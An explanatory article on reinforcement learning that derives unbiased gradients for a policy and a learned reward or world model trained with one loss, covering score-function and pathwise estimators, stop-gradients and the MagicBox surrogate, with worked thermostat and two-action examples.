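# Training a policy and a learned reward or world model with one loss: signs, unbiased gradients and risks

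## Policies, histories, expected return and learned models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a high total reward. The agent takes an action, receives an observation from its surroundings (the environment), and repeats this until the episode ends. For example, a robot arm moves and receives a camera image, or a chatbot writes a reply and receives the user's next message. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on what has happened so far. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, which are the numbers inside that rule.

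In textbook problems the environment supplies the reward, and training changes only the policy. Engineers often lack a usable reward or cannot run enough trials in the real environment. They then fit a second model to data, either a reward model that scores behaviour or a world model that predicts observations, and train the policy on it. The policy and the learned model usually have separate losses, the quantities that training minimises. A single loss can also train both, with a gradient that pushes the policy towards a higher return and the learned model towards a lower one. Whether such a loss works as intended depends on some details of probability and calculus, which need a little notation.

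### Histories and their probabilities

A history is the full sequence of actions and observations in one episode. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, write it as $h = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_n o_n$, with $a_i$ for the action and $o_i$ for the observation at step $i$. Let $h_{<i}$ stand for everything before step $i$, and $\theta$ for the policy's parameters. The policy gives the probability $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_{<i})$ of each action after each partial history. The environment gives the probability $\mu(o_i \mid h_{<i} a_i)$ of each observation after that action. The probability of a whole history is the product of all these terms:

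$$P(h \mid \theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_{<i}) \; \mu(o_i \mid h_{<i} a_i).$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear only in the policy terms, so changing $\theta$ affects how often each history occurs only through the actions the policy chooses.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models, explains the same product with a thermostat. This example also uses a thermostat, with invented numbers. The room is cold and the episode lasts one step. The policy switches the heater on with probability $\theta = 0.8$. The room warms with probability 0.9 if the heater is on and 0.1 if it is off. The history "on, warm" then has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The other three histories have probabilities 0.08 ("on, cold"), 0.02 ("off, warm") and 0.18 ("off, cold").

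Many textbooks write the product with states instead of histories, where a state is a summary of the present that is enough to predict what comes next. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives both versions, which have the same form. The version with histories is more general, because for an arbitrary environment no simpler summary of the past is enough (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). For chatbots, the product is usually much shorter. In the standard setup that Lambert describes, a prompt comes from a dataset, the whole reply counts as a single action, and the reply has no effect on the next prompt, so the only environment term left is the probability of the prompt.

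A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each complete history. In many problems that number is a sum of rewards collected step by step, perhaps with later ones counting for less, but nothing below depends on how the sum breaks down. The expected return is the average of $R(h)$ over the histories that the policy produces. With $R^*$ for the reward that the designer actually means, the true return is

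$$J^*(\theta) = \sum_h P(h \mid \theta)\, R^*(h).$$

If the reward is 1 for a warm room and 0 for a cold one, the thermostat's true return is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. For a general $\theta$ it is $0.1 + 0.8\,\theta$, so the best policy always switches the heater on and has a return of 0.9.

### Why engineers fit models of reward and environment

Unlike Atari games, tasks such as ordering food or answering email don't come with a score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes this lack of suitable reward functions as a main obstacle to using reinforcement learning outside games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) calls it "prohibitively expensive" to have a person watch and mark every episode when a system needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The paper's method used human feedback on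 less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and the experiments with human labels needed between half an hour and five hours of human time.

Language models have made human feedback more expensive. Lambert puts the cost of collecting human preference data at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. A contract of about half a million is considered small, and a typical delivery runs over six weeks. A reward model spreads this cost, because people judge a limited number of examples and the fitted model then scores as many histories as training requires.

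The main reason to use a world model is to save time, more than money. Leike and colleagues mention that a deep reinforcement learning system could take weeks of real time to learn one Atari game, and a physical robot can't run faster than real time. With a world model, engineers can generate synthetic histories and train the policy on those, which Murphy classifies as "background planning".

Fitting a reward model starts from comparisons, which some people find easier to give than scores. Christiano and colleagues showed a person two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Let $R_\phi(h)$ be the score that a model with parameters $\phi$ gives to a history, or to a clip from one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability that the person prefers $h$ to $h'$:

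$$P_\phi(h \succ h') = \frac{e^{R_\phi(h)}}{e^{R_\phi(h)} + e^{R_\phi(h')}}.$$

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Fitting means choosing $\phi$ to give high probability to the choices people made, by minimising the sum of $-\log P_\phi(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$ over the recorded pairs. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one clip is far better. The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no probability. The comparisons therefore do not determine the reward's zero point, and Christiano and colleagues set it themselves by shifting the rewards to an average of zero.

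A world model $p_\phi(o_i \mid h_{<i} a_i)$ replaces the environment terms $\mu$. It is trained on recorded transitions, each made up of the history so far, the agent's action and the next observation. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the $\phi$ that makes the recorded observations most probable. The terms for the policy that generated the records contain no $\phi$, so, as *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS* (2026) sets out, the likelihood is proportional to the product of the environment terms alone. The loss is the sum of $-\log p_\phi(o_i \mid h_{<i} a_i)$ over the records. If the heater warmed the room in nine trials out of ten, the best-fitting probability of warming is 0.9. The policy still determines which situations appear in the records. If a thermostat never switches the heater off, the records contain no evidence about how an unheated room behaves,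 so they don't constrain $\phi$ on that point.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the method behind the early ChatGPT. Lambert describes the recipe of that time in three steps. Engineers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. They then collect comparisons between pairs of replies, for something like 100,000 prompts, and fit a reward model to them. Last, on a further set of prompts of about the same size, the policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of replies that score well. (The paper on InstructGPT, the model from which the recipe comes, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.) With $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the reply,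 the last step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_\phi(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and sampled replies. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's distribution over replies is from that of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

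According to Lambert, training recipes had grown by 2026 to include many rounds of training for leading models, and for skills such as mathematics the reward often came from checking the answer, without a model of human preferences.

In the last step of the classic recipe, $\phi$ stays fixed. Lu, Wang and colleagues, in *URPO*, describe a frozen, separately trained reward model as typical of large pipelines, and they say that this separation limits performance. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) similarly say that training in stages produces a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Such a mismatch can arise because people compared replies from an earlier policy, and the current one may write replies unlike any of those.

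The reward model does not have to be frozen. In earlier work, Christiano and colleagues trained the policy on the current reward model while updating that model with fresh human comparisons of the policy's latest clips. They still used two losses. The reward model's loss contained only the human choices, and the policy's return could affect $\phi$ only by changing which clips the human saw. A single loss for both removes that separation, because the return itself then has a gradient with respect to $\phi$.

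### Losses, gradients and estimates

An objective is a quantity to maximise and a loss is a quantity to minimise. Machine-learning software minimises by convention, so to maximise the return $J$ a programmer gives it the loss $L = -J$. Lambert shows the standard code for policy training, with the minus sign at the front of the loss. A single overall minus sign works for one set of parameters, but not for two sets that should move in opposite directions.

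The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter. A gradient step adds a small multiple of the gradient to the parameters to increase the function, or subtracts it to decrease the function. The thermostat's return $0.1 + 0.8\,\theta$ has slope 0.8, so a step of size 0.1 that increases the return moves $\theta$ from 0.80 to $0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88$.

For a large neural network, software computes such slopes by automatic differentiation. It records each arithmetic operation in the calculation of the loss and applies the chain rule backwards through the record. Given $x^2$ at $x = 3$, it returns 6. But it differentiates the expression as written, which causes problems with samples. Suppose the thermostat runs once, the room warms, and the program stores a reward of 1. The stored number doesn't contain $\theta$, so automatic differentiation returns a slope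 of zero, even though the expected return depends on $\theta$. The solution is a surrogate loss, an expression built to have the correct gradient even though its value means little.

A stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}(x)$, tells the software to treat a quantity as a constant when differentiating, without changing its value. For example, the expressions $x \cdot \mathrm{sg}(x)$ and $x^2$ both equal 9 at $x = 3$, but the slope of the first is 3 and the slope of the second is 6. The frozen reference model in RLHF applies the same idea, since its outputs enter the calculation but its parameters receive no gradient. In a loss with two sets of parameters, stop-gradients can control which terms update which set.

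Training programs estimate the return and its gradient from samples, because the sum over all histories is far too long to compute. An estimate is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the quantity being estimated. A single run of the thermostat gives 0 or 1, and the average over runs is 0.74, so one run is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the return. If the runs instead date from an earlier stage of training, when $\theta$ was 0.5, they average 0.5. They are then a biased estimate of the present return, and ten thousand more old runs would not help. Histories sampled from the same policy that is being updated are called on-policy. The difference between noise and bias is especially important for gradients, because much of the noise cancels over thousands of small steps, while a bias can push the same way every time.

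### Learned return and true return

A policy that trains on a learned model climbs the learned return $J(\theta, \phi)$, which need not equal $J^*(\theta)$. The parameters $\phi$ enter it in different places depending on the model. With a reward model they sit in the score, and with a world model they sit in the probabilities of the histories:

$$J(\theta,\phi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \theta)\, R_\phi(h) \qquad \text{or} \qquad J(\theta,\phi) = \sum_h \Big[\prod_i \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_{<i})\, p_\phi(o_i \mid h_{<i} a_i)\Big] R^*(h).$$

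Suppose a world model of the thermostat has the heater warming the room with probability $\phi$ and is correct about everything else. The learned return is $\theta\phi + 0.1(1 - \theta)$. At $\phi = 0.95$ and $\theta = 0.8$, the learned return is 0.78, while the true return is 0.74. The gap is harmless here because the same policy is best under both returns. In more complex problems, a policy can raise the learned return by exploiting the model's errors while the true return falls, which is called overoptimisation.

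The learned return also has a slope with respect to $\phi$. In this example the slope is $\theta$, which is positive if the heater is ever on. Increasing $\phi$ therefore raises the learned return by making the model more optimistic, without making the room any warmer. Decreasing $\phi$ makes the model more pessimistic, and if nothing else acts on $\phi$, it ends at zero, where the model predicts that the heater never works. A data-fit term in the loss can prevent this by penalising $\phi$ for straying from the records of the ten trials. The policy then trains against a model that is pessimistic but still roughly consistent with those records.

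With a toy of this size, we can write out the learned return and differentiate it directly. With a neural network, we have only sampled histories and a loss computed from them. We then need to know whether differentiating that loss gives, on average, the gradient of expected return for both $\theta$ and $\phi$. We also need to know what happens over many steps when $\theta$ is updated to increase the objective and $\phi$ to decrease it. These are separate questions, because the two sets of parameters can cycle even when the gradients are exact, while biased gradients can make them converge to the wrong point.

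## How a loss on sampled histories gives the gradient of expected return

Suppose a policy chooses once between two actions. It picks action 1 with probability $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta) = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$ and action 2 otherwise. The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 2 earns 0, so the expected return is $J(\theta) = p$. Its exact gradient is the slope of the sigmoid, $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $\theta = 0$, where both actions have probability 0.5.

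A training program usually has no formula for $J$, so it has to get 0.25 from a batch of sampled actions and their rewards.

### From a sum over histories to an average

Let $R(h)$ be the reward of a history, either the true one or a learned one, and assume for now that it does not contain $\theta$. The gradient of expected return is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J(\theta) &= \nabla_\theta \sum_h P(h \mid \theta)\, R(h) && \text{(definition)} \\
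&= \sum_h R(h)\, \nabla_\theta P(h \mid \theta) && \text{(gradient moved inside the sum)} \\
&= \sum_h P(h \mid \theta)\, R(h)\, \nabla_\theta \log P(h \mid \theta) && \text{(since } \nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P\text{)} \\
&= \mathbb{E}\left[R(h)\, \nabla_\theta \log P(h \mid \theta)\right] && \text{(definition of an average)}
\end{aligned}
$$

A program can't estimate $\sum_h R(h) \nabla_\theta P(h \mid \theta)$ directly by sampling histories, because the slopes $\nabla_\theta P$ are not probabilities. They add up to zero, and some are negative. But $\nabla_\theta \log P = \nabla_\theta P / P$, so we can replace $\nabla_\theta P$ with $P\, \nabla_\theta \log P$. Each term is then weighted by $P(h \mid \theta)$, so the sum is the average of $R(h) \nabla_\theta \log P(h \mid \theta)$ over the histories that the policy produces.

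The logarithm also turns the long product for $P(h \mid \theta)$ into a sum:

$$\log P(h \mid \theta) = \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_{<i}) + \sum_i \log \mu(o_i \mid h_{<i} a_i).$$

The environment's probabilities $\mu$ do not contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero and they drop out:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(h) \sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_{<i})\Big].$$

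The sum inside the brackets is the score. The environment affects the result by helping determine which histories occur, but the program doesn't need its probabilities or derivatives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the mathematical reason the method works with physical robots, black-box simulators and reward models fitted to human preferences. The same cancellation happens if a world model $p_\phi$ replaces $\mu$, because $p_\phi$ depends on $\phi$ but not $\theta$. The reward can also be a black box. Graduate Descent's *The likelihood-ratio gradient* mentions that it could come from human annotators or "impenetrable perl scripts".

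*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) gave the name REINFORCE to a class of algorithms that adjust a network's weights along this gradient. The formula is also called the score function estimator or the likelihood-ratio estimator.

In the two-action example, the score of action 1 is $1 - p = 0.5$ and the score of action 2 is $-p = -0.5$. Sampling action 1 therefore gives an estimate of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and sampling action 2 gives −0.5 × 0 = 0. Each happens half the time, so the estimates average 0.25. This is the exact gradient, so the estimate is unbiased even though neither sample gives 0.25 by itself.

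### A surrogate that software can differentiate

The average of the sampled rewards has zero gradient with respect to $\theta$, as in the thermostat example, because the stored rewards do not contain $\theta$.

The derivation shows what to write instead. Let $\log \pi_\theta(h)$ stand for the sum of the policy's log-probabilities along a history. For $m$ sampled histories $h_1, \dots, h_m$, the program maximises

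$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(h_j)\; \mathrm{sg}\big(R(h_j)\big),$$

or gives minus this expression to software that minimises. Differentiating it with the samples held fixed produces reward times score, averaged over the batch, which is the estimator above. (*Off-Policy RL* (2025) also gives a version with a ratio of probabilities in place of the logarithm, which has the same gradient but a different value.)

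The value of the surrogate is not a measure of performance. In the two-action example, action 2 contributes nothing because its reward is zero, and action 1 contributes $\log p$. The average value is therefore $p \log p$:

| Probability of action 1 | Expected return | Average value of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.046 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.230 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.347 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.095 |

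A policy that takes the good action once in a hundred tries has a higher surrogate value than one that takes it nine times in ten. The surrogate's value therefore doesn't show whether the policy is improving during training, and engineers should plot the average reward instead. OpenAI's *Part 3*, an introduction to policy optimisation, notes that the surrogate is not a loss function in the usual sense, because the distribution of the data depends on the parameters. The surrogate has the right gradient only at the value of $\theta$ that produced the samples, so the program needs new samples after each step.

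### When the reward depends on the policy's parameters

If $\theta$ also appears in the reward, the product rule adds a second term:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_\theta(h)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(h)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(h)\right].$$

The score term accounts for the change in how often each history occurs, and the direct term accounts for the change in its return. Differentiating the plain average of sampled rewards gives only the direct term.

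The gradient of the Kullback–Leibler penalty in RLHF has both terms. The penalty is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(h) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h)$ over histories sampled from the current policy, so $\theta$ affects both the sampling and the quantity averaged. Suppose the reference policy picks action 1 with probability 0.8, while the current policy has $\theta = 0$. The log-ratio is −0.470 for action 1 and 0.916 for action 2, so the divergence is 0.223. Its exact slope in $\theta$ is −0.347, which is negative because raising $\theta$ brings the policy closer to the reference.

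The score term is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.470) + 0.5 × (−0.5) × 0.916 = −0.347. This is the whole gradient, because the direct term is the average of the score, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0. A program that averages the sampled log-ratios and differentiates the result computes only the direct term, so its gradient is zero on average and the penalty does not pull the policy towards the reference. *Off-Policy RL* derives the general result.

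For parameters that appear only in the reward, such as the $\phi$ of a reward model, the direct term is the entire gradient.

### The general result for stochastic computation graphs

In *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) extended this calculation to any program that mixes random draws with ordinary functions. They draw the program as a graph in which each node is an input (such as $\theta$), a deterministic function of the nodes that feed into it, or a random draw whose probabilities depend on the nodes that feed into it. Some deterministic nodes are costs, and a reward is a cost with the opposite sign. The aim is to find the gradient of the expected total cost.

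Their Corollary 1 gives a surrogate for it:

$$L = \sum_{w} \log p(w \mid \mathrm{DEPS}_w)\, \hat{Q}_w + \sum_{c} c(\mathrm{DEPS}_c), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c c\Big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

The sum over $w$ covers the random draws. $\mathrm{DEPS}_w$ is the set of inputs and earlier draws that determine the probabilities for $w$. The factor $\hat{Q}_w$ is the total of the costs that $w$ can influence, and the hat means the program treats it as a constant at its sampled value. This sum supplies the score term, which makes a draw less likely if high costs followed it.

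The sum over $c$ adds up the costs themselves, and its gradient gives the direct term. This gradient is non-zero only when a cost depends on $\theta$ through a chain of differentiable functions with no random draw in between.

The proof follows the derivation above, but with more factors. Schulman and colleagues write the expected cost as an integral over the product of the probabilities of all the draws, apply the product rule, and rewrite each $\nabla p$ as $p\, \nabla \log p$.

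The random draws in a history are the actions and the observations. The observations contribute nothing to the gradient for $\theta$, because $\log \mu$ does not contain $\theta$. If rewards arrive step by step, $\hat{Q}$ for the action at step $i$ includes only the rewards from that step onwards, because an action cannot change earlier rewards. Leaving out those earlier rewards removes noise without adding bias. If there is one reward for the complete history, as with a chatbot's reply, $\hat{Q}$ is $R(h)$ for every action, and the sum over $w$ reduces to $\log \pi_\theta(h)\, \mathrm{sg}(R(h))$.

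The hat on $\hat{Q}_w$ is easy to overlook in code. Without a stop-gradient, and with a reward that contains $\theta$, the software also differentiates the reward inside the product. This yields an extra term $\log \pi_\theta(h)\, \nabla_\theta R_\theta(h)$, which does not belong in the gradient. Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, restate the surrogate with the constants marked. For one history, in the notation used here, it is

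$$\log \pi_\theta(h)\; \mathrm{sg}\big(R_\theta(h)\big) + R_\theta(h).$$

The result of Schulman and colleagues also requires a program to be differentiable only along paths that lead from $\theta$ to a random draw or a cost without passing through another draw. When the policy samples its action, every path from $\theta$ to the environment passes through that draw, so the environment doesn't have to be differentiable. Its dynamics can be unknown and even discontinuous, as when a robot's foot hits the floor. They also apply the result to environments with hidden states, where the policy depends on all past observations.

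### Conditions for an unbiased estimate

Each condition below protects one step of the derivation.

1. The histories must come from the current policy. The average in the formula weights each history by $P(h \mid \theta)$ at the present $\theta$, and samples from another policy have other weights. Suppose the batch dates from a time when the policy picked action 1 with probability 0.2, and $\theta$ has since risen to 0. The estimates then average 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 instead of 0.25. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same warning about histories from a past policy. A program can correct the average by multiplying each estimate by the history's present probability divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. For action 1 this factor is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which brings the average back to 0.25. The environment's terms cancel in the division,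 so the program needs only the two policies' probabilities.

2. The reward must not depend on $\theta$, or else the loss must include the direct term. The derivation moved the gradient past $R(h)$ as if it were a fixed number. The Kullback–Leibler penalty happens to have a direct term that averages zero, so leaving it out does no harm there. But suppose the reward includes a charge of $0.1\,\theta$ for large parameters, whatever the action. The charge is the same for every history, so its score term averages zero and its direct term of −0.1 is all there is. A loss without the direct term would ignore the charge altogether.

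3. The gradient and the average must be exchangeable. With finitely many histories and differentiable probabilities they always are. With continuous actions the sum becomes an integral, and the exchange can fail. Suppose a policy picks a number between 0 and $\theta$, with all numbers equally likely, and the reward is the number itself. The expected return is $\theta/2$, which has a slope of 0.5. The probability density is $1/\theta$, so the score is $-1/\theta$ for every sample, and reward times score averages −0.5. The estimate has the wrong sign, because it misses the larger numbers that become possible as $\theta$ grows. Schulman and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the density to be continuous in $\theta$. Here the density at any given number jumps up from zero as $\theta$ passes it. The bell-shaped distributions common in robotics do not have this problem.

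4. Every action that matters must have positive probability. The logarithm step divides by $P(h \mid \theta)$, and a history with probability zero never appears in a batch even if its probability has a slope. Suppose $\theta$ were itself the probability of action 1, starting at 0. The return would then have a slope of 1, but the policy would only ever take action 2, and every estimate would be zero. If the histories come from a different policy, that policy too must give positive probability to everything the current one might do. The sigmoid never reaches zero exactly, but it can come close. At $\theta = -10$, action 1 turns up about once in 22,000 samples, and all the other estimates are zero. The estimator is then unbiased and nearly useless. Graduate Descent compares this to solving a maze by running around in it at random.

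5. A baseline must not depend on the action that it helps to judge. A baseline $b$ is a number that the program subtracts from the reward to reduce noise. It leaves the average alone because the average score is zero: $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$. The baseline can come out of this sum as a common factor only if it is the same for every action, which is also the condition in *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019). If it were equal to the reward of whichever action the policy took, every estimate would be zero. It may depend on anything that came before the action. Weber and colleagues define a baseline more broadly, as any quantity whose product with the score averages zero.

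A baseline can greatly reduce the noise. With $b = 0.5$ in the two-action example, action 1 gives 0.5 × 0.5 and action 2 gives (−0.5) × (−0.5). Both are 0.25, so the noise disappears. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change which action is better, but without a baseline the estimates become 5.5 and −5. They still average 0.25, but estimating that average accurately would take a very large batch. This matters for reward models fitted to comparisons, because comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores.

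### Differentiating through the sample

The score estimator makes no use of the slope of the reward. If a robot's reward falls smoothly with its distance from a target, the slope of the reward shows directly which way to move. The pathwise estimator uses this information. It writes the action as a differentiable function of $\theta$ and of some random noise $\varepsilon$ whose distribution does not contain $\theta$, for example $a = \theta + \varepsilon$. All the dependence on $\theta$ is now inside the average, and the gradient is

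$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R(\theta + \varepsilon)\big].$$

Suppose a controller sets a heater's power to $a = \theta + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The electricity costs $a$ immediately. At the next step the room is $a$ degrees warmer, which is worth $2a$. The total reward is $-a + 2a = a$, so the expected return is $\theta$ and its gradient is 1. The pathwise estimator returns exactly 1 for every sample. The score estimator multiplies the total reward by the score, which is $\varepsilon$ here. The result, $a\varepsilon$, also averages 1, but its standard deviation is about 5.2 at $\theta = 5$.

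This lower-noise method needs more derivatives. To get the slope of 2 from the warmer room, the program must differentiate the room's response to the heater. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) points out this dependence on a model of the environment. The reward must also vary continuously with $\theta$ when the noise is fixed, so the method can't be used directly with discrete actions. In the two-action example, a program could draw a random number between 0 and 1 and take action 1 if the number is below $p$. For any given draw, a tiny change in $\theta$ almost never changes the action, so the pathwise slope is 0 instead of 0.25. The same problem arises with a chatbot, which chooses among discrete words.

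Schulman and colleagues say that the score estimator tends to have higher variance than the pathwise estimator, often growing in proportion to the number of sampled variables, but that the pathwise estimator has high variance when the function is rough. Long episodes can create this roughness, because small changes early on have large effects later. *Model-Based Reparameterization Policy Gradient Methods* reports exploding variance and slow convergence on long tasks.

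Engineers often know the reward function, because they wrote it, without knowing how the environment responds. A tempting shortcut is to differentiate only the reward and leave the environment out. Lan, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *Model-free Policy Learning with Reward Gradients*, derive what such an estimate is missing. They write $s$ for the state, $a = f_\theta(\varepsilon; s)$ for the action, $r$ for the immediate reward, $s'$ for the next state, $v(s')$ for the expected return from there on, and $\gamma$ for a discount on later rewards. Averaged over the states that the policy visits, with earlier ones counting for more, the gradient is

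$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\, r\big(s, f_\theta(\varepsilon; s)\big) + \gamma\, v(s')\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

The pathwise term in $r$ covers the action's effect on the immediate reward. The score term in $v(s')$ covers its effect on the next state and everything after it. Leaving out the score term generally biases the gradient estimate, even if $r$ is the true reward and its slopes are exact. For the heater without discounting, the reward term alone gives −1, from the electricity cost, and a controller that followed it would keep turning the heater down. The score term is the average of $2a\varepsilon$, which is 2, so the two terms add up to the correct slope of 1. The reward term is sufficient by itself only in one-step problems, where there is no next state.

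Lan and colleagues built a training algorithm on the combined formula and compared it with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Over 30 runs on each of six simulated control tasks, their algorithm did clearly better on three and slightly better on a fourth, while PPO did better on the other two. In these experiments, they used the slopes of a fitted reward model. In a simpler test problem, they also tried the slopes of the true reward, which led to faster learning but a similar final level.

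They also prove that the estimate can stay unbiased with a fitted reward, under conditions that include fitting the model to the slopes of the true reward. The proof does not cover their algorithm, which fits the reward's values instead, as is usual for reward models. A model can match the values closely and still have quite different slopes, and a policy trained by differentiating through the model is updated using those slopes.

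## One loss for two sets of parameters: where the signs come from

A reward model has parameters of its own, and the learned return has a slope in those too. Suppose the reward model for the two-action problem stores one number per action, $\phi_1$ for action 1 and $\phi_2$ for action 2. The policy still picks action 1 with probability $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta)$, so the learned return is

$$J(\theta, \phi) = p\,\phi_1 + (1-p)\,\phi_2.$$

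At $p = 0.9$, $\phi_1 = 1$ and $\phi_2 = 0$, the slope in $\theta$ is $p(1-p)(\phi_1 - \phi_2) = 0.09$. The slopes in $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are 0.9 and 0.1. If one loss trains the policy and the reward model from the same samples, its gradients must average to these three numbers, apart from any sign the programmer flips on purpose.

### The gradient for each set of parameters

The score term is the whole gradient for $\theta$, and the direct term is the whole gradient for $\phi$:

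$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R_\phi(h)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(h)\right], \qquad \nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(h)\right].$$

The formula for $\phi$ needs no logarithm, because changing the scores doesn't change which histories occur. So the plain average of the sampled rewards has the right gradient in $\phi$, even though it has no gradient in $\theta$.

The second formula weights each history by its probability under the policy. Raising $\phi_1$ by 0.01 raises the return by 0.009, because the policy takes action 1 nine times out of ten. A neural reward model uses the same parameters to score all histories, so a step that changes the scores of common histories also changes the scores of similar histories that the policy rarely produces.

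### Why reward times log-probability fails

The usual surrogate for a policy is $\log \pi_\theta(h)\, \mathrm{sg}(R(h))$. Programmers can leave out the stop-gradient when the reward doesn't contain $\theta$ and nobody is training $\phi$, since it then makes no difference. If the program starts to train $\phi$ as well, the same line of code becomes wrong. The software differentiates the product $R_\phi(h) \log \pi_\theta(h)$ with respect to $\phi$ and gets $\log \pi_\theta(h)\, \nabla_\phi R_\phi(h)$. In the example, the averages are:

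| Parameter | True derivative of $J$ | Average derivative of the product |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| $\phi_1$ | 0.9 | 0.9 × log 0.9 ≈ −0.095 |
| $\phi_2$ | 0.1 | 0.1 × log 0.1 ≈ −0.230 |

The mistake is easy to miss because the policy still trains correctly. Both derivatives for the reward model have the wrong sign, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. Their sizes are also in the wrong order, with the rare action getting the larger one. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) mentions in passing that the correct estimator has no term of this form.

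Even if the negative sign is wanted, to train the reward model against the policy, the product gives steps of the wrong size. If the policy always takes action 1, an adversary should lower $\phi_1$ at full strength, but the product gives $\phi_1$ a slope of zero. With long histories, the steps are too large. A reply of 500 words, each with probability 0.5, has a log-probability of about −347, so the reward model's step is hundreds of times too large, and it grows with the length of the reply.

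With continuous actions even the sign is unreliable, because a probability density can exceed 1. Suppose a robot's movement follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The log-density is about 1.4 at the centre and about −0.6 at 0.2 metres away, so the product pushes the scores of these two movements in opposite directions. Measuring in centimetres instead flips the sign at the centre, where the log-density becomes −3.2.

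### A surrogate that is right for both

One repair is to add the reward as a separate term, which gives $\log \pi_\theta(h)\, \mathrm{sg}(R_\phi(h)) + R_\phi(h)$. This is the general surrogate of Schulman and colleagues for a single history. Foerster and colleagues combine the two terms into one with the factor

$$B_\theta(h) = \exp\big(\log \pi_\theta(h) - \mathrm{sg}(\log \pi_\theta(h))\big),$$

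which they call MagicBox. The two logarithms have the same value, so $B_\theta(h)$ always equals $e^0 = 1$. Its gradient isn't zero, because the software treats the second logarithm as a constant:

$$\nabla_\theta B_\theta(h) = B_\theta(h)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(h) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(h).$$

The surrogate is $B_\theta(h)\, R_\phi(h)$. Differentiating it with respect to $\theta$ gives reward times score, and differentiating it with respect to $\phi$ gives $1 \times \nabla_\phi R_\phi(h)$. In the two-action example, these gradients average 0.09, 0.9 and 0.1, which are the correct values. The surrogate's value is the sampled reward, so its average is the learned return, and a programmer can plot it during training.

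The factor also equals $\pi_\theta(h)/\mathrm{sg}(\pi_\theta(h))$, the ratio that Schulman and colleagues list as an alternative form of their surrogate. Foerster and colleagues prefer the exponential for numerical stability. The 500-word reply has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-151}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the ratio would become zero divided by zero. The exponential avoids this problem because it uses the difference of logarithms.

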